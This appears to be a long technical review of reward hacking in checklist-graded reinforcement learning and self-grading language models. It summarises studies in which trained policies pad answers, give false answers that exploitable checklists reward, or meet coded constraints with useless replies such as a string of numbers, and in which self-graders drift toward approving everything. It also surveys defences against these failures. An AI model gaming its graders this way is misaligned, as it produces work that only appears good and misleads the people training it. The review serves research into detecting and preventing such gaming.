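Anna's letter wins marks because the grader misjudges its tone. A letter can also win marks from an accurate grader if the checklist is incomplete. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak external grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

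Every 25 training steps, a panel of three leading models checked the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit. A credit counted as wrong if all three rejected it. On medical questions, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. In 36% of the cases where a grader wrongly gave credit, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In another 35%, the grader gave credit for something the response didn't state. The rest were loose matches, such as accepting the right general topic in place of the specific point. A grader makes this last kind of mistake if it passes Anna's letter on theme because the letter contains the words "your friend of many years".

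The stronger grader didn't solve the second problem. When the panel compared medical responses using the checklist, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the checklist, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's responses were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that about 90% of the checklist weight rewarded including something, while less than 9% rewarded getting facts right or leaving things out. This imbalance would explain why the trained model wrote longer answers containing more false claims, though they don't prove that it caused the decline.

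They also propose a warning sign that needs no outside grader. The policy writes some responses with the checklist in view, and a program measures how much less probable those responses are when the policy can't see the checklist. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to do what the checklist requires without being shown it. With the weak grader, the difference stopped shrinking at about the time quality, as judged by the panel, peaked, while the training reward kept rising. This measure would be useful in self-grading, although it can't reveal that the checklist is incomplete.

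A checklist can require a false answer. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write checklists for questions that the supplied documents couldn't answer. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents gave no such figure, but one model's checklist gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0%. An answer written to exploit the checklist scored 100 out of 100, and an honest one scored 36. This kind of exploit succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 questions, depending on which model wrote the checklists. No model was trained on these checklists, so the figures show how often they could be exploited, not how often a model would learn to do so in training.

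### Changing how the criteria add up

Adding up points for separate criteria lets a response make up for a serious failure with several easy successes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how much this matters by training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions, using Doubao-mini as the external grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the trained model's responses for coverage, using a detailed checklist for each conversation. It also scored them for appropriateness, using criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were kept out of training, such as whether a response stated an emergency referral clearly.

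| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points for separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with a tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grading answers by adding up points raised coverage by 5.5 and cut appropriateness by more than half. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Length wasn't the main cause of the drop in appropriateness, since answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate.

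The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases and graded them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A policy could therefore get a higher reward by dropping the advice and adding a few medical terms.

Their preferred remedy puts related criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns credit only if the response meets every criterion. Each group also has a failure clause describing a fault that cancels the credit whatever else the response contains. For the refund letter, the group for tone might include this clause: "The letter fails if the refusal itself reads like an official notice, however affectionate the rest is." Anna could then no longer make up for her second sentence by adding more hugs,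 though the grader would still have to recognise that the sentence reads like an official notice.

No version of the reward brought appropriateness back to 54.1. The group scores are still added together, so a longer response can still score higher. In medicine, giving one score for the whole checklist worked about as well as the new method, which suggests that the benefit comes mainly from no longer rewarding each item separately.

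Under the ordinary sum of points, appropriateness rose by 16.0 points in writing but fell by 28.9 in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue. Two judges who compared writing samples without a checklist also preferred the trained model almost every time. The researchers can't yet explain this exception, but it is important for anyone training on tone and style because writing may be one of the safer uses of checklist rewards.

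### Changing which criteria count

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Rubric Dropout* that policies exploit checklists partly because the same criteria count at every training step. Many of these criteria are generic, such as "well-organized", so a policy that learns to open every answer with a neat list can earn the same point on thousands of prompts.

In one experiment, Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the external grader, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger grader, scored the responses every 20 steps as a check. With the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, scores from both graders rose at first. Claude's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's scores fell about 22 points from their peak.

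One remedy is to ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step. All responses to the same prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. Ignoring about half the criteria raised the stronger grader's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peak scores barely changed, so the method mainly slowed the later decline. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak.

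Yang and colleagues got slightly better results when they dropped similarly worded criteria as a group, because otherwise a near-duplicate could keep rewarding the same trick. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses produced worse results than making no change, perhaps because the policy was already exploiting those criteria.

Dropout suits long checklists. The method always keeps at least three criteria, so it could drop only one of the refund letter's four. Whenever the question about warmth remained, endearments would earn as much credit as before.

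### Meeting the constraints and ignoring the request

Even perfect checks can reward a useless response. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied constraints that code can check, so no language model had to judge them during training. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a question well until they added the constraint that the response must include exactly five numbers. It then replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The response passed the check, but the quality score fell from 9.33 to 2.00 out of ten.

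Training on such checks made this more common. Across five model set-ups with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the average score for meeting constraints rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of ten, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. Likewise, a short, simple and friendly note about an old friendship that never mentions the refund would get full marks on the refund letter's four criteria, because they leave out the refusal.

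Yoon and colleagues added a small bonus for responses that look like plausible answers to the request without its constraints. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. A program measures each answer's per-token probability given only the request, and the two values set a range. During training, a response within the range earns an extra 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. A response below the range keeps its ordinary reward, and one above it gets no reward. The upper limit is necessary because policies rewarded simply for producing probable responses began repeating phrases.

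With this bonus, the models met constraints 34.6% of the time and quality averaged 4.59, slightly above where it started. The gain in meeting constraints was less than half as large as before, but the models still answered the question. They also beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons on three checklist benchmarks that include broader constraints, compared with 14 for models trained only on the code checks.

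The bonus is attractive for self-grading because it needs no extra grader, but it may not suit every soft constraint. Most letters refusing a refund are formal, so an affectionate one about catching crabs is an improbable answer to the request alone. If the starting model's own attempt at warmth was stiff, a much warmer letter's probability could fall below the range that earns the bonus, while the stiff letter's fell within it.

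## Training safeguards for a model that grades itself

Freezing a copy of the grader stops it from drifting, but a frozen grader can become less reliable as the model's outputs change. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) observed this in models that both produce images and judge how well an image fits its prompt. At first, a frozen judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with those of outside graders, where 1 is perfect agreement. As training changed the images, the correlation fell to 0.18.

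Letting the judge share weights with the generator caused a different problem. The judge got worse during training, even though the updates treated its scores as constants. On a fixed set of good and bad images, its AUC (roughly the chance that it scores a good image above a bad one) fell from 0.81 to 0.63, while a frozen judge stayed at 0.81. Chen and Pan's remedy is to lock the judge after 250 steps and have outside graders score a small share of the images, which is no longer self-grading in the strict sense. Other researchers have tried to keep the judge and generator in one set of weights and control how the grading changes.

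### Four additions to the loop

Dash and colleagues designed their method, Soft-SVeRL, to counter the two causes they give for always-yes collapse: the model's overconfidence about its own responses and the pull towards lenient verdicts. It makes four additions to the training loop:

1. The grader votes three or eight times on each criterion, which gives the yes-rate.
2. The model practises grading on a fixed set of gold examples. Each has an instruction, a response, a criterion and a known correct verdict, and the model earns a reward of 1 for matching that verdict and 0 otherwise.
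3. The program adds the policy's recent responses to this practice material, a step known as replay. It labels a criterion "yes" if the yes-rate was at least 0.75 and "no" if it was at most 0.375, and leaves out anything in between.
4. When a response fails overall, a penalty makes the "yes" votes it received less likely.

The combined objective is:

J = J_gen + λ_v J_ver − λ_p J_part

J_gen is the ordinary checklist reward for writing, and the repeated verdicts make it less noisy. J_ver rewards correct verdicts on gold and replayed examples, to address the overconfidence. The gold examples give the model a standard independent of its own opinions, and replay lets it practise on the kind of text it currently writes. J_part is the yes-rate on the criteria that the penalty covers, and subtracting it counters the tendency to grade leniently. The two λ values set the strength of the grading practice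 and the penalty. The penalty needs no extra grading because it reuses the votes from the scoring step.

Gold examples also guard against the rising grades seen in the meta-rewarding experiments, because a "yes" earns nothing when the correct verdict is "no".

Dash and colleagues justify the penalty by asking which changes to the grader would make a policy trained on its scores more likely to write good responses. Suppose the policy maximises its reward while staying close to a reference model. The best such policy gives each response a probability proportional to:

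(probability under the reference model) × exp(R / b)

R is the response's reward, and b sets how closely the policy must stay to the reference model. Since the probabilities have to add up to 1, raising every reward by the same amount changes nothing. The grader can make good responses more likely only by raising their yes-rates relative to those of the policy's usual responses. With r_k as the yes-rate on criterion k of K, the gradient is:

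(1 / bK) × Σ [average of ∇r_k over good responses − average of ∇r_k over the policy's responses]

Training on examples labelled "yes" approximates the first average, and the penalty approximates the second. The penalty deliberately covers only some of the policy's responses, because penalizing all of them would also discourage correct "yes" votes on good letters.

### The rules applied to one letter

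The refund letter scored earlier had yes-rates of 1.0, 0.875, 0.5 and 0.25 from eight votes per criterion. It passed two of the four criteria, so it failed overall.

| Criterion | Yes-rate | Replay label | Does the penalty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 150 words | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Warm tone | 0.875 | Yes | Yes |
| Theme of a long friendship | 0.5 | Left out | Yes |
| Clear to a ten-year-old | 0.25 | No | Yes |

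The penalty formula selects every criterion that received at least one "yes" on a response that failed overall, although Dash and colleagues describe it as covering criteria with mixed votes. It therefore includes the letter's word limit, where all eight votes were "yes". If the letter is under 150 words, the penalty discourages eight correct verdicts because the letter failed on theme and reading level. Meanwhile, replay trains the model to answer "yes" to the same question about that letter. Of the letter's 21 "yes" votes, 15 are on criteria it passed, so a strong penalty could seriously harm accurate grading.

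The same formula doesn't guard against the opposite extreme, a grader that approves everything. The penalty doesn't apply to a letter that passes every criterion, so such a grader would never trigger it, and replay would label every criterion "yes". Only the gold examples could then correct the grader.

Replay can also preserve a consistent mistake. If the grader votes "yes" eight times on the warmth of a letter full of polite office phrases, that letter becomes a training example of warmth. Chen and Pan tested a judge that learned only from its own labels. Over five rounds of 2,000 steps, they repeatedly updated the judge on current images it had labelled, then froze it again. Each update helped only briefly, and the peak correlation with outside graders fell from 0.50 to 0.19. Dash and colleagues combine replay with gold examples, which should help, but the image experiment is a good reason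 not to use replay alone.

### How much the additions helped

Dash and colleagues tested the method on constraints that code can check, again with Command R7B.

| Set-up | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89 |
| Gold examples, three votes, penalty weight (λ_p) 0.5 | 74.77 |
| Penalty weight reduced to 0.1 | 75.56 |
| Replay added | 76.27 |
| Eight votes instead of three | 77.02 |

Every set-up improved on the starting model, whereas self-grading without safeguards lowered the score to 55.1 by step 400. But the total gain is about 3 points, or 17 of the 541 test prompts, and each change in the table accounts for only four or five prompts. The researchers also tried several learning rates and reported the best run for each set-up. The order of the middle rows could easily be due to chance. Training with larger external graders raised the same model's score above 82 in 200 steps.

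These runs lasted 100 steps, so they don't show whether the safeguards prevent collapse or only delay it. Dash and colleagues also didn't test the method without the penalty or without gold examples. A weaker penalty worked better than a stronger one, so having no penalty might have worked better still.

The gain from eight votes may come partly from a change in which examples the grader learned from, as well as from less noise in each measured yes-rate. With three votes, replay labels a criterion "yes" only if all three are "yes", while with eight it needs six.

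### Finding gold examples for tone

A program can produce as many gold examples as needed for a word limit, but a person has to read letters to label them for warm tone, and careful readers may disagree. Dash and colleagues list the need for gold labels as a limitation and leave open-ended writing to future work.

Rankings may be easier to collect, because people can often say which of two letters is warmer even when they disagree about whether either is warm enough. Lu and colleagues trained their self-grading policy on ranked responses. They argue that a model without such outside data may learn to exploit weaknesses in its own rewards.

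Developers could also create examples whose labels follow from how they were made. Ren, He and colleagues did this for their reward model by having a model answer with and without a constraint. For the refund letter, one prompt would include the request for warmth and the other would leave it out. A model asked for warmth can still write something stiff, so some labels would be wrong and people would need to check at least a sample.

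### Removing updates that would change the grading

Zhu and colleagues avoid the need for correct verdicts by changing the weight update itself. Their method, Projection Decoupling Defense, reduces the part of each update that would alter the model's grading. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the model answers 16 questions. These question–answer pairs, called probes, stay the same throughout.
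2. At the start of each round, the program computes how strongly the model leans towards a positive verdict on each probe. On a safety task, this verdict score is log P("safe") − log P("unsafe"). The program also computes the score's gradient, which shows how changes to the weights would affect it.
3. The model writes and grades new answers, and DPO proposes an update to the weights, Δ.
4. The program removes a share α of the part of Δ that would change the verdict scores.

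The formula for the last step is:

Δ′ = Δ − α Q Qᵀ Δ

The columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the 16 gradients, so Q Qᵀ Δ is the part of the update in those directions. Setting α = 0.5 halves the predicted change in every verdict score. The prediction becomes less accurate during a round because the program computes the gradients only at the start.

Suppose a model had just two weights, and only the first affected its verdicts. If DPO proposed raising the weights by 0.4 and 0.3, the method would raise them by 0.2 and 0.3.

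This method suits soft constraints because nobody has to decide the right answers to the probes, which could be 16 refund letters, each with the question "Is the tone warm?" But it limits improvements in grading as well as damage to it, so a model that starts out mistaking office phrases for warmth will probably keep doing so.

### Where the projection helped

The main tests repeated the three-round safety experiment, with GPT-5 again judging how many answers were safe. The method made the biggest difference to Llama-3.2-3B. Under ordinary self-grading, its share of safe answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. With the projection, it fell only to 84.4%, though the model would still have been safer without any self-grading.

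The model's fidelity fell from 71.8% to 67.9% during training, so by the end it disagreed with GPT-5 on 32.1% of answers. Only 15.6% of answers were unsafe, which means at least half of the disagreements must have been safe answers that the model rejected. Its grading was therefore poor, but not because it had come to approve everything.

The projection lowered final quality by 0.2 to 0.3 points for three models that were already stable. Zhu and colleagues also ran adversarial tests, selecting or altering the training questions to make self-grading fail. The table shows the final quality of Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 89.9%, in ordinary training and in one of these tests.

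| Share removed (α) | Ordinary training | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2% | 74.5% |
| 0.25 | 92.1% | 76.9% |
| 0.5 | 91.9% | 85.2% |
| 0.75 | 90.8% | 85.4% |
| 1 | 90.5% | 85.5% |

Removing more than half added almost no protection and did more harm in ordinary training. To find out why, the researchers used known correct verdicts to check what the method removed at α = 0.5. In ordinary training, about 45% of the removed part (measured by squared size) would have improved the grading and 40% would have harmed it, with the rest unclear. In the adversarial test, 15% would have improved it and 76% would have harmed it. The projection is therefore most useful when training is already damaging the grader.

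Smaller updates don't explain the benefit of removing the directions that affected verdicts. In the adversarial test, quality was 85.2% with those directions removed. When Zhu and colleagues instead shrank the updates to the same size without selecting any directions, quality was 79.4%. Removing random directions gave 79.9%.

The projection compares less favourably with a frozen grader. In the same test, a frozen copy of the starting model kept quality at 87.7%, higher than the projection did. With Qwen2.5-7B, the projection scored 81.7% and the frozen grader 79.4%. In ordinary training, Llama-3.1-8B reached 91.9% with the projection and 91.5% with the frozen grader. These differences are small, so freezing the grader remains a serious alternative when there are resources to run a second copy of the model.

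The projection adds little overhead. With 16 probes, it added 58 seconds to a round of about 40 minutes and required an extra 4.2 GB of GPU memory and 12.9 GB of RAM. Using 128 probes instead of 16 raised quality in the adversarial test by only 1.3 points, and computing the probes took more than eight times as long.

The probes need to resemble the task. Safety probes raised quality by 10.7 points in the adversarial test on safety questions, but by only 2.8 points on general-knowledge questions and 3.2 on reasoning questions. Probes about warmth might therefore do little to protect verdicts on theme or reading level. Zhu and colleagues tested the method only with DPO, where the grader changes between rounds. With GRPO, it changes at every step, so developers would have to decide how often to recompute the gradients.

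### Training criteria to separate success from failure

If the policy writes its own criteria, those can drift too, since it could learn to write questions that its responses easily pass. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tackles this problem in text games about crafting and cooking, which don't involve tone. The policy, Qwen3-4B, divides a task into subtasks, hands them to copies of itself, and then uses the same weights to judge how well each copy did.

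Before a copy of the policy starts a subtask, the policy writes a weighted list of criteria. The program then freezes the list so that nobody can change the criteria to suit the result. Afterwards, the policy scores the work from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and the weighted sum becomes the copy's reward. An unfinished subtask scores 0.

The policy learns to write criteria in separate updates. Lyu and colleagues decided against using success on the whole task as the reward for this, because the criteria and the work could adapt to each other and raise the scores without any real improvement. Instead, the program runs the same subtask eight times from the same starting point. A game program or an external language model then decides which attempts succeeded. For each pair of a success i and a failure j, the loss is:

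loss = max(0, δ − sᵢ + sⱼ)

Here, s is an attempt's score under the frozen criteria, and δ is the margin by which a success should beat a failure. If δ is 0.2, a success scored 0.7 and a failure scored 0.6 give a loss of 0.1. Raising both scores equally doesn't reduce the loss, so the policy gains nothing by writing easier criteria. If every attempt gets full marks, the loss for each pair is 0.2.

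A loss like this could have revealed the problem with the sharpened question about warmth, which led the grader to pass Anna's scolding letter about the broken net and fail her warmer one about catching crabs. If people had marked the crab letter as the success, the sharpened question would have had a loss of 1.2, because the crab letter scored 0 and the scolding letter scored 1. The plain question "Is the tone warm?" would have had no loss if the grader answered it correctly for both letters.

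Training the criteria raised average success from 72.3% to 74.8% in the crafting game and from 51.1% to 60.3% in the cooking game. When Kimi, an external model, wrote and applied the criteria in the crafting game, success was 73.1%. These are averages of three runs that varied by about a point, so the policy's small lead over Kimi is weak evidence that the policy had become the better grader. The larger gain in the cooking game is more convincing evidence that training the criteria helped.

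The outside verdicts were essential. Lyu and colleagues also tried adding a reward for criteria that spread the scores widely, which needs no labels, but success in the crafting game fell to 65.8%. Criteria can spread the scores widely and still give the high scores to failures.

In one version, the policy practised writing criteria, but external pass-or-fail verdicts still supplied the reward for each subtask. Compared with the same set-up without the practice, average success rose from 68.9% to 72.5% in the crafting game but fell from 51.9% to 45.6% in the cooking game.

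The method reduced outside grading but didn't eliminate it. In the cooking game, training took about 44,000 calls to the external judge, compared with 148,000 when that judge scored every subtask. For refund letters, people or a stronger model would still have to decide which letters had succeeded. The ranking loss also trains only the writing of criteria, so a policy could learn to write a good criterion for warmth and still misjudge whether a letter meets it.

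## Graders and checklists from outside the policy

Even the best-protected self-grading runs relied on a stronger model to write their checklists and on examples with known correct verdicts for grading practice. Developers who accept that much outside help could also use a separate grader. How much they would gain depends on whether the policy is bad at judging responses or at writing the checklist questions.

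### Swapping the grader and the checklist

Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B for 200 steps with different combinations of grader and checklist author, keeping the grader fixed within each run. The scores in the table are from IFEval, so this evidence covers only constraints that code can check. The model scored 73.89 before training and 87.20 after training with rewards computed by code.

| Checklist author | Frozen starting policy as grader | GPT-OSS-20B as grader | GPT-OSS-120B as grader |
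|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Not reported | 75.07 | 80.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.83 | 82.41 | 84.00 |
| None (the true constraints) | Not reported | 85.90 | 86.58 |

With DeepSeek-R1's checklists, grading with the frozen copy produced no gain, while the external graders added 8.5 and 10.1 points. Self-grading with all its safeguards had reached 77.02, though after 100 training steps rather than 200.

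The checklist mattered almost as much as the grader. When the policy's own questions replaced DeepSeek-R1's, the gain with the 20B grader shrank from 8.5 points to 1.2. Using the true constraints from the training data as the checklist brought the score within 1.3 points of training with code. So with this grader, flaws in DeepSeek-R1's checklists lowered the score by about 3.5 points. The grader's own mistakes lowered it by only about 1.3, even though it accepts 28% of failed constraints.

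The 120B grader was much better at handling poor questions. It led the 20B grader by 5.9 points with the policy's checklists, but by only 0.7 with the true constraints. The two had also been about equally accurate on individual criteria with the true constraints. The larger grader may be better at using the full instruction, which is included in the grading prompt, to interpret a poor question. For example, a checklist for the refund letter might include the question "Does the letter mention being ten years old?" A grader that applies this literally will fail most good letters, while one that uses the instruction may treat it as a question about reading level.

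The grader's mistakes would probably matter more with soft constraints. When a checklist question correctly states a 150-word limit, the grader has little to interpret. But even if "Is the tone warm?" exactly repeats the requirement in the prompt, the grader still has to decide what counts as warm.

### Criteria from the policy itself

In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also found that a policy was worse at writing criteria than at applying them. They trained Qwen3.6-27B to carry out requests in AppWorld, a collection of simulated apps, so this evidence comes from tool use, not writing. GPT-5.4 proposed criteria after reading each attempt at a task, merged the proposals into one list, and graded every attempt against it. The researchers then sent the same prompts to the policy and compared its output with GPT-5.4's.

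When given a finished checklist, the policy agreed with GPT-5.4 on 89.4% of 60,689 verdicts. A grader that passed everything would have agreed on 72.0%. In most disagreements, the policy was more lenient than GPT-5.4. It passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 failed, and failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 passed.

The policy did worse at writing criteria. Its proposals covered 21% of GPT-5.4's criteria, while GPT-5.4 covered 43% of its own when it wrote a new set for another attempt at the same task. When merging proposals, the policy kept about 15 criteria per task and GPT-5.4 kept six. Many of the extra criteria were passed by every attempt, so they couldn't help distinguish good attempts from bad during training.

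The policy also became more lenient during training. In the first quarter of the run, it passed 22.1% of the cases that GPT-5.4 marked as failures, and in the last quarter it passed 34.9%. GPT-5.4 supplied all the rewards in this run, so the policy gained no reward by approving more. This suggests that leniency can grow as a side effect of learning a task. But GPT-5.4 was also finding fewer failures by the last quarter, and the ones that remained may have been harder to spot.

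In a separate run, the policy did all the grading itself, and a criterion counted as passed only if all three separate verdicts were passes. The policy's average over five measures of success rose from 41.2% to 52.1%. Using GPT-5.4 instead gave 55.7%, and training on the apps' own pass-or-fail tests gave 51.0%. Self-grading therefore worked well here, but the resulting model succeeded less reliably than the one trained with GPT-5.4. When a task counted only if the model solved it in all three attempts, the averages were 33.7% with self-grading and 40.9% with GPT-5.4.

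A bad checklist can make a grader less accurate than no checklist at all. In *C2* (2026), a Qwen3 model picked the better of two responses 61.0% of the time without a checklist and 62.4% of the time with a randomly chosen model-generated one. Its accuracy was 74.7% with checklists that GPT-5 rated highly and 49.3% with those GPT-5 rated poorly. Some of this difference is built into the test, because the ratings partly reflected how well each checklist separated the preferred response from the rejected one.

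### Labels that need no human reader

*Instructions are all you need*, which Ren and colleagues presented at a major language-processing conference in July 2026, uses a small reward model, a compromise between self-grading and a large external grader.

GPT-4o wrote up to five constraints for each of 3,000 simple instructions. Each instruction then became a series of prompts that added the constraints one at a time, and a model answered every prompt. For a letter refusing a refund, one prompt might ask for under 150 words, and the next might also ask for a warm tone. The letter from the second prompt becomes a positive example of warmth and the letter from the first a negative one, without anyone having to read them.

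The reward model is a classifier, which gives a probability f that a response meets a constraint. If oₖ is the response to the version with k constraints, and cₖ is the constraint that this version added, the training loss is:

loss = −Σ [log f(oₖ, cₖ) + log(1 − f(oₖ₋₁, cₖ))]

If the classifier gives the positive letter a 0.9 probability of being warm and the negative letter 0.2, the pair contributes 0.33 to the loss. If it gives both letters 0.9, the pair contributes 2.41, so training will push the negative letter's probability down.

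That is a mistake if the negative letter is also warm. A model can easily write a warm letter without being told to, particularly if an earlier constraint asked for the theme of a long friendship. The opposite mistake happens when the model tries to write a warm letter but writes a stiff one.

The formula shows what these mistakes do. The classifier minimises its loss by estimating how likely it is that a letter of this kind came from a prompt containing the constraint. Suppose the model writes a warm letter 90% of the time when the prompt asks for warmth, and 60% of the time when it doesn't. With equal numbers of both prompts, an ideal classifier that could distinguish only warm from cold would give:

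warm letter: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

cold letter: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2

The warm letter still scores higher, so GRPO can still reinforce warmth. But warmth changes the score by only 0.4, while a constraint that the model always meets when asked, and never otherwise, would change it by 1. Warmth would therefore affect the total reward less than that constraint. If asking for warmth made no difference to how the model wrote, the scores would be equal and the policy would learn nothing about tone.

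The classifier might also learn to detect whether the prompt asked for a quality instead of whether the text has it. Few people or models write "this warm letter" unless the prompt mentioned warmth, so even a cold letter containing the phrase could score well, and a policy might learn to add it.

### How good the labels are

Ren and colleagues had three annotators rank five responses to each of 50 instructions by how well they met the constraints. The rankings matched the expected order with a Kendall's τ of 0.94, so about 97% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. But the training labels are based on neighbouring versions, which make up only four of the ten pairs in each group. If all the misordered pairs were neighbours, about 7.5% of neighbouring pairs would be in the wrong order. The test also can't detect that a warm letter is wrongly labelled "not warm" if the other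 letter is warmer.

The researchers then trained a second classifier on human labels. It was 86.1% accurate on a held-out tenth of the data, compared with 85.3% for the one trained on automatic labels. Using automatic labels therefore reduced accuracy very little, but both classifiers were wrong about one time in seven.

Some of the "soft" constraints in this work are actually hard constraints, such as a published example that limits the response to 25 words. A later test by the same group, in *LsrIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026), is closer to tone and theme. They trained a classifier with the same method and compared it with majority votes from three people on 1,800 soft constraints. People agreed with 87% of its passes, and it passed 84% of the constraints that people judged met, for an F1 score of 0.86. This is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how many constraints the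 responses met. If they met more than about three-quarters, a grader that passed everything would have had a higher F1.

### Comparing the trained policies

The strongest argument for the classifier comes from the results of training with it as the source of reward. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. Agreement is Kendall's τ against human rankings of responses to instructions with five constraints, and time is the seconds needed to grade a group of five responses. CFBench and FollowBench, unlike IFEval, include soft constraints.

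| Source of reward | Agreement | Time | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 61.7 | 36.0 | 41.7 |
| Self-rewarding | – | – | 65.1 | 39.0 | 44.1 |
| Peng and colleagues' small grader | 0.61 | 7.4 | 69.1 | 41.0 | 41.6 |
| Ren and colleagues' classifier | 0.61 | 0.3 | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 |
| QwQ-32B, one constraint at a time | 0.75 | 37.1 | 72.5 | 46.0 | 51.1 |

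The classifier is more than 100 times as fast as the larger grader, QwQ-32B, because it outputs a probability instead of writing out its reasoning. The policy trained with the classifier was almost as good on IFEval as the one trained with QwQ-32B, but scored four points lower on CFBench.

Training with the classifier also produced a better policy than training with Peng and colleagues' grader, although the two matched human judgments equally well on these instructions. This may be partly because the classifier's reward uses probabilities. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same classifier, found that the IFEval score fell from 71.7 to 69.9 when the reward used yes-or-no verdicts instead.

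On medical and scientific questions, a grader's accuracy is also only loosely linked to the quality of the policy it trains. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared yes-or-no verdicts with scores from 0 to 10 for each criterion. With GPT-OSS-20B as grader, the 0-to-10 scores were less accurate in all four settings but produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons. Finer scores leave fewer ties, so GRPO has more differences to learn from. A larger grader didn't always help much. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter grader with GPT-OSS-20B improved one small policy on all four tests, but changed another policy's scores by less than 0.01 out of a maximum of 1.

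The classifier beat self-rewarding by 6.6 points on IFEval for the model in the table. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which started at 73.9, the classifier gave 78.9 and self-rewarding 75.2. However, the two methods also scored responses differently. The self-rewarding runs used Yuan and colleagues' five-point prompt, which gives one score to the whole response. The classifier runs judged each constraint separately and used code to check the hard constraints, which are the only kind IFEval measures. Removing the code checks would cut the 6.6-point lead to 2.4.

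A fairer test would let the policy grade itself on the same list of constraints, with the same code checks. Ren and colleagues don't report such a test, so their results favour grading by constraint over a single general score, but don't show whether the policy or an outside grader should do the grading. The results also provide little evidence about the quality of the prose. On WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks, the two models in this comparison gained 0.3 and 0.1 points, from 5.3 and 5.7. A stronger 8-billion-parameter model fell from 7.6 to 7.1.

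The paper describes its method as free of external supervision, but GPT-4o supplied the constraints. This helped substantially, because the training program had an exact list and didn't need to extract one from the instruction. Dash and colleagues' policies got a similar advantage from the true constraints. A real request for a refund letter is written in ordinary prose, so someone or something would have to identify that it asks for warmth before the classifier could judge the letter's warmth.

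### What the options cost

The costs below come from different experiments and equipment, so they are only a rough guide.

| Option | Computing for grading | Labels | Use of a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-grading with Dash and colleagues' safeguards | Three or eight votes per criterion, plus grading practice | Examples with known verdicts | Writes the checklists |
| Frozen copy of the policy | A second model as large as the policy | None | Writes the checklists, in Dash and colleagues' test |
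| Ren and colleagues' classifier | One processor, alongside eight for training | Automatic for soft constraints | Writes the constraints |
| QwQ-32B | Eight processors in Peng and colleagues' runs | None | Gives every verdict |
| GPT-5.4 | $1,607 per 100 steps in *DRACO* | None | Writes every criterion and gives every verdict |
| Code | Very little | None | None, but it covers only hard constraints |

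In *DRACO*, self-grading cost $316 per 100 steps, about a fifth of the cost of grading with GPT-5.4, even with three verdicts on each criterion. Grading a whole checklist in one call also saves money. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on their medical and scientific questions, the 3-billion-parameter grader became more lenient, while GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

A frozen copy of the starting policy can grade answers without a stronger model, and it prevented most of the later losses in Zhu and colleagues' safety experiments. But its grades are of little use for training if the starting policy is a poor judge, as Command R7B was. Using a stronger grader still has risks. Models from several families accept some of the same wrong answers, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that responses could get worse overall even with a strong grader.

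A stronger model could also write responses for the policy to imitate. Dash and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-120B, and the policy reached 81.93 on IFEval. It reached 84.20 after 500 steps of reinforcement learning with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B as grader. Imitation lowered the policy's score on a mathematics test from 87.6 to 83.6, while reinforcement learning raised it to 89.6.

Limited access to a stronger model is probably best used for writing checklists. Dash and colleagues' policy wrote eight responses per instruction, and most checklists had five to eight questions, so each checklist was typically used for 40 to 64 verdicts. The stronger model can also write all the checklists before training starts, while an external grader has to grade responses at every training step.
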